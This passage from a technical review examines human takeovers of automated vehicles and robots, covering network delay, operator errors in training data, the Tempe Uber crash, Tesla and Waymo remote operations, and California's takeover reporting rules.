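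Delay also makes it harder to stabilise the vehicle. Suppose a car is 1 metre to the right of its lane's centre, and in each step the operator moves it left by the full error shown on the screen. Without delay, one correction is enough. If the picture is one step old, the operator still sees the 1-metre error after correcting it and moves the car another metre to the left. If the operator continues this way, the car swings from side to side indefinitely. Correcting only half the visible error each time makes the swings die out, but the car takes longer to settle. Remote operators therefore have to steer more cautiously, even though an emergency may not leave them enough time to do so.

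Remote drivers face difficulties besides network delay. *Identification and Classification of Human Performance related Challenges during Remote Driving* (2025) analysed 183 cases in Las Vegas in which a safety driver in the vehicle intervened because of the remote driver's performance.

### How operators' errors enter the training data

Operators' errors can harm the controller long after the takeover because it learns from the recorded data. If the program stores ten samples a second and the operator responds after 2.5 seconds, the controller acts wrongly for 25 samples before the first correction. HG-DAgger leaves these samples out, and the method of Spencer and colleagues, if it looks back only 5 samples, labels the other 20 as good enough. For a remote operator, the program must also match each command to the picture the operator saw, rather than the one the vehicle's camera is recording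 when the command arrives. The methods for delayed takeovers described earlier correct some of these errors if they estimate the delay well.

Late corrections also tend to be sharper. In Mole and colleagues' experiment, halving the time left at takeover made the driver's first steering movement about 80 per cent larger. A sharp turn may be right so close to the edge, but it is a bad example if the operator turned too far or if the controller's sensors don't show how urgent the situation was. Squared error then gives the sharp turn extra weight, because for a controller that currently steers straight ahead, a movement 1.8 times as large adds 3.2 times as much to the error. If the operator overshoots and steers back, the controller may learn both swings. Li and colleagues acknowledge that their corrections contain "panic-induced noise" and leave filtering it to future work.

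Late takeovers can also distort a safety threshold. Kelly and colleagues base their threshold on the ensemble's disagreement during only the last quarter of takeovers, because the controller is then closest to its final form. But by then the operator may have come to trust the controller and may step in later. If the ensemble's disagreement grows during that delay, the threshold will be too high and some dangerous states will count as safe.

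Some takeovers don't indicate a mistake. Wang and Zhou began with 16,446 takeovers and kept 6,206 after excluding unclear cases and those in which the driver wanted to turn, change lanes or stop at a light. In behaviour cloning, a needless takeover does little harm if the human drives well, because it adds another example of normal driving. RLIF penalises takeovers, so a needless one teaches the controller to avoid something that was acceptable.

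When an operator misses a danger, the record contains no correction, and a method that treats the absence of a takeover as approval counts the dangerous action as good enough. If one of Paula and colleagues' drivers had not intervened when the car braked for no reason, such a method would have recorded the braking as acceptable. Long, quiet sessions produce the most of these inferred approvals, and operators are also most likely to stop paying attention during them.

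## Records from deployed vehicles and robots

Most of the experiments on attention took place in simulators. Companies that run automated vehicles on public roads also rely on people to help or correct their controllers, and accident investigations and regulators' files record some of the ways this has failed.

The companies use people in three roles, which the California Department of Motor Vehicles defines separately in its 2026 rules, *Order to Adopt*. A test driver, usually called a safety driver, sits in the driver's seat, watches the road and can take over immediately. A remote driver steers, brakes or accelerates in real time from somewhere else. A remote assistant gives the car information or advice, such as a new goal, while the controller keeps driving.

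Only safety drivers and remote drivers control the car directly, so only they can take over as the operators in the experiments did. California requires that a remote assistant be able to stop the car in its current path, but the assistant can't steer it around an obstacle.

### The Tempe crash

On the evening of 18 March 2018, an Uber test car with a safety driver behind the wheel struck and killed a woman pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. In its report, *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), the NTSB, the US agency that investigates transport accidents, reconstructs the last seconds before the crash from the car's recordings.

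| Time before impact | Speed | Event |
|---|---|---|
| About 6 s | 20 m/s | The operator looks down towards a phone that is streaming a television show |
| 5.6 s | 20 m/s | The radar detects the pedestrian, and the software classifies her as a vehicle |
| 5.2 to 2.6 s | 20 m/s | The classification changes repeatedly between unknown object and vehicle, then to bicycle |
| 1.2 s | 19 m/s | The software recognises an emergency and begins a one-second pause without emergency braking |
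| About 1 s | – | The operator looks up |
| 0.2 s | 18 m/s | The pause ends, an alarm sounds and the software starts a gradual slowdown |
| 0.02 s | 17 m/s | The operator starts to steer |

The software never classified the woman as a pedestrian. Each time it changed its classification, it discarded the record of her earlier movement. It therefore predicted that she would either stay where she was or travel along the next lane, although she was walking across the road.

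Uber had programmed the one-second pause because it feared that false alarms would cause violent and unnecessary manoeuvres. During the pause, the software checked the hazard and looked for another path. The operator was supposed to take over during this time, but no alarm sounded when the pause began. After the pause, the software braked hard only if this could still prevent the collision. Otherwise it sounded an alarm and slowed the car gradually, so the design relied on the operator in emergencies the software couldn't handle.

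An attentive operator would probably have had enough time to stop. The car was 74 metres from the woman 3.9 seconds before impact. If the operator had taken 2.5 seconds to respond, the car would have travelled 50 metres in that time. Full braking, at the 9 metres per second squared that the Tempe police calculated for this car and road, would have taken another 22 metres, so the car would have stopped just short of her. The NTSB also concludes that an attentive operator could probably have avoided the crash or made it less severe. The alarm sounded when the car was less than 4 metres from the woman.

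The repeated changes of classification were a possible warning sign. A monitor that flagged them as uncertainty might have alerted the operator earlier, though Uber's worry about false alarms would apply to it too.

The NTSB names the operator's distraction by the phone as the probable cause, and Uber's weak risk assessment and oversight of operators as contributing factors. Uber had reduced the crew from two operators to one. A camera filmed the operator, but the company rarely checked whether operators followed its procedures. Uber had also switched off Volvo's collision warning and automatic emergency braking without fully replacing them. After the crash, Uber brought back the second operator, began monitoring operators' attention in real time and made Volvo's systems available again.

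The operator took over only 0.02 seconds before impact and didn't brake until 0.7 seconds after it. The record therefore contains no correction that could teach a controller to avoid the crash.

### Tesla's remote drivers and on-board monitors

US companies must report crashes of automated vehicles to NHTSA, the federal road safety regulator. Tesla began offering robotaxi rides in Austin, Texas, in June 2025 with safety monitors on board. The company kept its crash descriptions confidential until May 2026.

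*Tesla FSD and Robotxis Become Less Safe Than Humans* (Motorhead, 2026), a commentary on these filings, counts five crashes that happened while a remote driver was in control. In four of them, the car had stopped or couldn't proceed before the remote driver took over. The description of the fifth gives no reason for the takeover.

Press reports on the filings confirm three of the five crashes. In Austin in July 2025, a car would not move forward and the monitor asked for support. Electrek (2026) reports that the remote driver accelerated, turned left and drove up a kerb. The car hit a metal fence at 8 mph, causing a minor injury. Engadget's *New crash data highlights the slow progress of Tesla's robotaxis* describes this crash and another in Austin in January 2026, both with a monitor behind the wheel and no passengers. The third happened in Houston, where a car had stopped on a dead-end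 road. According to Walford (2026), in *Autonomous & Self Driving Vehicle News*, the remote driver steered it onto a grassy slope and hit a tree stump at 2 mph. Of 22 Tesla reports, this was the first to list a remote driver as the driver type. The counts of five crashes and of four cars that were already stuck depend on Motorhead's reading of the filings.

In the July 2025 and Houston crashes, the remote driver took over to move a stationary car, not to prevent an imminent collision, and the takeover caused the crash. Having a second person on board didn't prevent the two crashes in Austin.

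Low speed limits the harm a remote driver can do. Tesla allows its remote staff to drive at up to 10 mph, according to *Remote Back Seat Operators*, a 2026 investigation of seven US companies by the office of Senator Edward J. Markey. At that speed, a car travels 1.8 metres during a network delay of 0.4 seconds. None of the seven companies would disclose how often its remote staff help, so nobody outside Tesla can calculate how often one of its remote takeovers ends in a crash.

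Motorhead also counts 19 crashes with monitors on board and 24 without. Judging whether monitors prevented crashes requires knowing how far the cars drove in each arrangement. Motorhead gives nearly 2 million miles for the cars without monitors up to September 2026, or roughly one crash per 80,000 miles, but no figure for the cars with them. If the cars with monitors drove 1 million miles, they crashed more often, about once per 53,000 miles, but if they drove 3 million, they crashed about half as often as the cars without monitors. *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people*, from the US road safety institute IIHS, explains that companies must report crashes but not how far their vehicles drive, or whether a human driver was involved in those miles.

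The two groups also drove at different times, since Tesla began removing monitors only in January 2026. The software and the cities where the cars drove may have changed in between. A company may also remove monitors first where its cars already drive well, which would make the cars without monitors look safer than they would be elsewhere.

The totals also include crashes that a takeover could hardly have prevented. In one that Electrek describes, an SUV hit a Tesla from behind as it moved forward at 2 mph.

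The filings don't clearly separate the controller's mistakes from the human's either. NHTSA (2026) analysed 1,493 crashes in which the automated system was engaged at any point in the 30 seconds before impact, so these may include crashes in which a person was steering at impact. Motorhead notes that Tesla reported its system as engaged in all five remote-driver crashes. NHTSA calls its results descriptive statistics and makes no safety claims.

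### Waymo's remote assistants

Motorhead found no remote driver in control in more than 2,700 crash reports from Waymo and its competitor Zoox. For Waymo, this mainly reflects how its remote assistants work. Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026) explains that the cars send them specific questions, and the controller can use or reject their advice. The assistants don't watch any car continuously. In February 2026, about 70 of them were on duty at any time for 3,000 vehicles.

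One exception is a US-based team that handles crashes and other incidents and could move a stopped vehicle, according to The Star's *Waymo defends use of remote assistance workers in US robotaxi operations* (2026).

As in robot-gated control, the machine decides when to involve a person, but here the person normally doesn't take control. One assistant can support many cars because nobody has to watch them. Network delay also matters less than it does for a remote driver, because the controller still handles immediate dangers. However, if the controller misses a danger, it won't ask for help with it. Uber's software recognised the emergency in Tempe 1.2 seconds before impact, which would have been too late to get useful advice.

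Bad advice can also make a vehicle act dangerously. All seven companies told Markey's office that their systems would ignore unsafe advice, but the office cites an NTSB investigation of a Waymo car that relied on incorrect information from a remote assistant and passed a school bus while the bus's stop sign was out.

### When many cars need help at once

In December 2025, a power failure cut electricity to nearly a third of San Francisco and disabled many traffic lights. Waymo's controller treats a dark traffic light as a four-way stop, but it sometimes requests confirmation from a remote assistant that it is safe to go. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) reports that the company's cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals in one day. But confirmation requests built up, and cars waiting for answers added to the congestion. Walford puts the number of stalled cars at nearly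 1,600.

Such a backlog can arise even when staffing is generous on an ordinary day, if all the cars meet the same problem at once. Suppose one assistant supports 43 cars and can answer 120 requests an hour, at 30 seconds each. If each car asks once an hour, the assistant is busy for 21.5 minutes. If an outage makes each car ask four times an hour, 172 requests arrive and the backlog grows by 52 an hour.

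A car that is unsure what to do usually stops and asks for help, as the safety researcher Philip Koopman told Fortune (2025). This works well for one car on a quiet street. In the outage, stopped cars held up traffic, and Stanford CIS, a centre for internet law, observed that some robotaxis blocked others. Staff may then have to free the cars in a particular order, which is difficult if the system treats each car separately. A stopped car can create a hazard or an obstacle for everyone else, which theoretical models don't account for when they assume that a learner can safely do nothing when in doubt.

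Koopman called the event an "operational management failure" rather than a fault in the cars' software. Missy Cummings, a researcher at George Mason University, told Insurance Journal (*Waymo's San Francisco Outage Raises Doubts Over Robotaxi Readiness During Crises*, 2025) that the event showed the need to regulate remote operations. Waymo eventually suspended its service in the area and directed its cars to pull over and park.

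Waymo also updated the software across its fleet so that its cars receive information about power failures, which is meant to let them cross dark junctions more decisively. The company had introduced the confirmation requests as a precaution early in its deployment. Reducing these requests shortens queues but also removes a human check, so the change is safe only if the controller judges these junctions well by itself.

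California's new rules require a company to explain how it decides how many remote assistants to have available. A company that tests driverless cars must also report every month on those that became stuck, including whether several were blocking a lane within 50 metres of each other.

### What takeover counts measure

Since 2014, California has required companies that test automated vehicles to report how often a safety driver took control because of a technical failure or another concern. The state calls these events disengagements. California DMV's *Autonomous Vehicle Permit Holders in California Logged More Than 9 Million Test* (2026) explains that the reports cover testing on public roads, not commercial operation under a deployment permit.

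The table gives the 2025 figures for three companies, taken from *New CA DMV Numbers Show Uber Robotaxi Partner Nuro Could Not Go*, a statement by the advocacy group Consumer Watchdog.

| Company | Test miles | Disengagements | Miles per disengagement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zoox | 1,213,646 | 20 | 60,682 |
| Waymo | 3,346,709 | 174 | 19,234 |
| Nuro | 157,561 | 244 | 646 |

These figures do not measure safety, so they do not show that Zoox's cars are three times as safe as Waymo's or 94 times as safe as Nuro's. The DMV warns that the reports are not designed for comparing companies. Test routes differ, and Robohub's *What do California disengagement reports tell us?* (2019) had already pointed out that companies also differ in what they report.

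Comparing a company's disengagement rates from year to year is only slightly better. Nuro drove 2,044 miles per disengagement in 2024 and 646 in 2025. Harder routes or more cautious safety drivers could have caused the drop, though Consumer Watchdog treats it as evidence of poor technology.

The number of takeovers depends on the operator as well as the controller. An operator who takes over at the first sign of trouble raises the count, while one who is looking at a phone lowers it. The company's instructions also affect the count. Uber expected its operators to intervene in emergencies only if a collision was imminent, a rule that keeps takeovers rare but leaves the operator very little time. A company can lower its published count by telling its safety drivers to wait longer.

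California abandoned the measure in new rules adopted on 28 April 2026, which California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026) summarises. Starting 120 days after the rules take effect, companies must instead file monthly reports of takeovers in response to a system failure, meaning a malfunction that prevents the automated system from driving reliably. California DMV's *Final Statement of Reasons* explains that the old reports included precautionary and routine takeovers and "did not provide meaningful safety insights". Companies and other interested parties had asked for the change, partly to avoid the work of reporting routine events.

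The new measure removes many needless takeovers from the count, and a company can't leave out a failure because a simulation predicts that it would have been harmless. But the company still decides what counts as a failure. Uber's system reported no sensor or system fault on the trip that ended in the Tempe crash. If the operator had taken over three seconds earlier, the company would have had to judge whether repeated misclassification was a malfunction or just a mistake. The new definition includes degraded performance, so this case probably should count. If a danger goes unnoticed, there is still no takeover to report.

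Companies must also report hard braking by the automated system on roads with a speed limit of at least 35 mph. An event counts if the car slows by at least 3 metres per second and brakes harder than 5 metres per second squared for half a second. This criterion doesn't depend on an operator's judgement, but it misses cases where the car should have braked and didn't. The car in Tempe slowed only gently before the impact, so the company would not have had to report its braking, though it would have had to report the crash separately.

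### How takeovers reach the next version of the software

Companies have said little in public about how they use takeovers to change their controllers. In *Aurora Responses to Request for Information*, a letter on behalf of the self-driving truck company Aurora, Interiano (2026) states that the company records every remote assistance session and reviews the recordings and related data to improve its product and internal policies. Interiano does not say whether the recordings train the driving software directly or only help engineers decide what to change.

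In its account of the power failure, Waymo likewise describes analyzing the event and using that analysis to make an update. It does not describe training the controller to copy the assistants' answers.

A controller could learn different things depending on who intervened. A safety driver's takeover provides examples of steering and braking to copy, sometimes from emergencies. A remote driver's takeover also provides these examples, but in the Tesla crashes with known circumstances, the driver was slowly moving a car that had become stuck. A remote assistant's answer contains no steering or braking, but the controller could use it to learn when it is safe to proceed, so that the car asks for help less often.

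Takeovers also become scarce as a controller improves. If each of Waymo's 174 reported disengagements had included ten seconds of human driving, the year of testing would have produced 29 minutes of corrections. Waymo may also record many routine takeovers that it didn't have to report, but those are less likely to contain the rare dangers that would be most useful for training.

None of these companies' accounts describes a controller that learns from takeovers while it is operating. The changes they describe are consistent with offline updates. Waymo sent its outage update to the whole fleet, and in 2018 Uber's test Volvos all ran the same software. This doesn't prove that every company works in batches, but a company with a large fleet has a strong reason to test updates before release. Waymo's cars drive more than 4 million miles a week. If a faulty update caused one additional crash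 per million miles, the fleet would have about four more crashes every week until somebody found the fault. An update can also quickly give every car the correction for a mistake that only one of them made.

California's reports and NHTSA's crash files don't cover robots in homes and factories. The evidence about how these robots are trained comes from the trials described earlier, in which π∗0.6 learned between batches of data and Gu and colleagues' robot learned during the session. It is unclear whether any company that remotely operates home or factory robots for customers updates the robots' controllers live.
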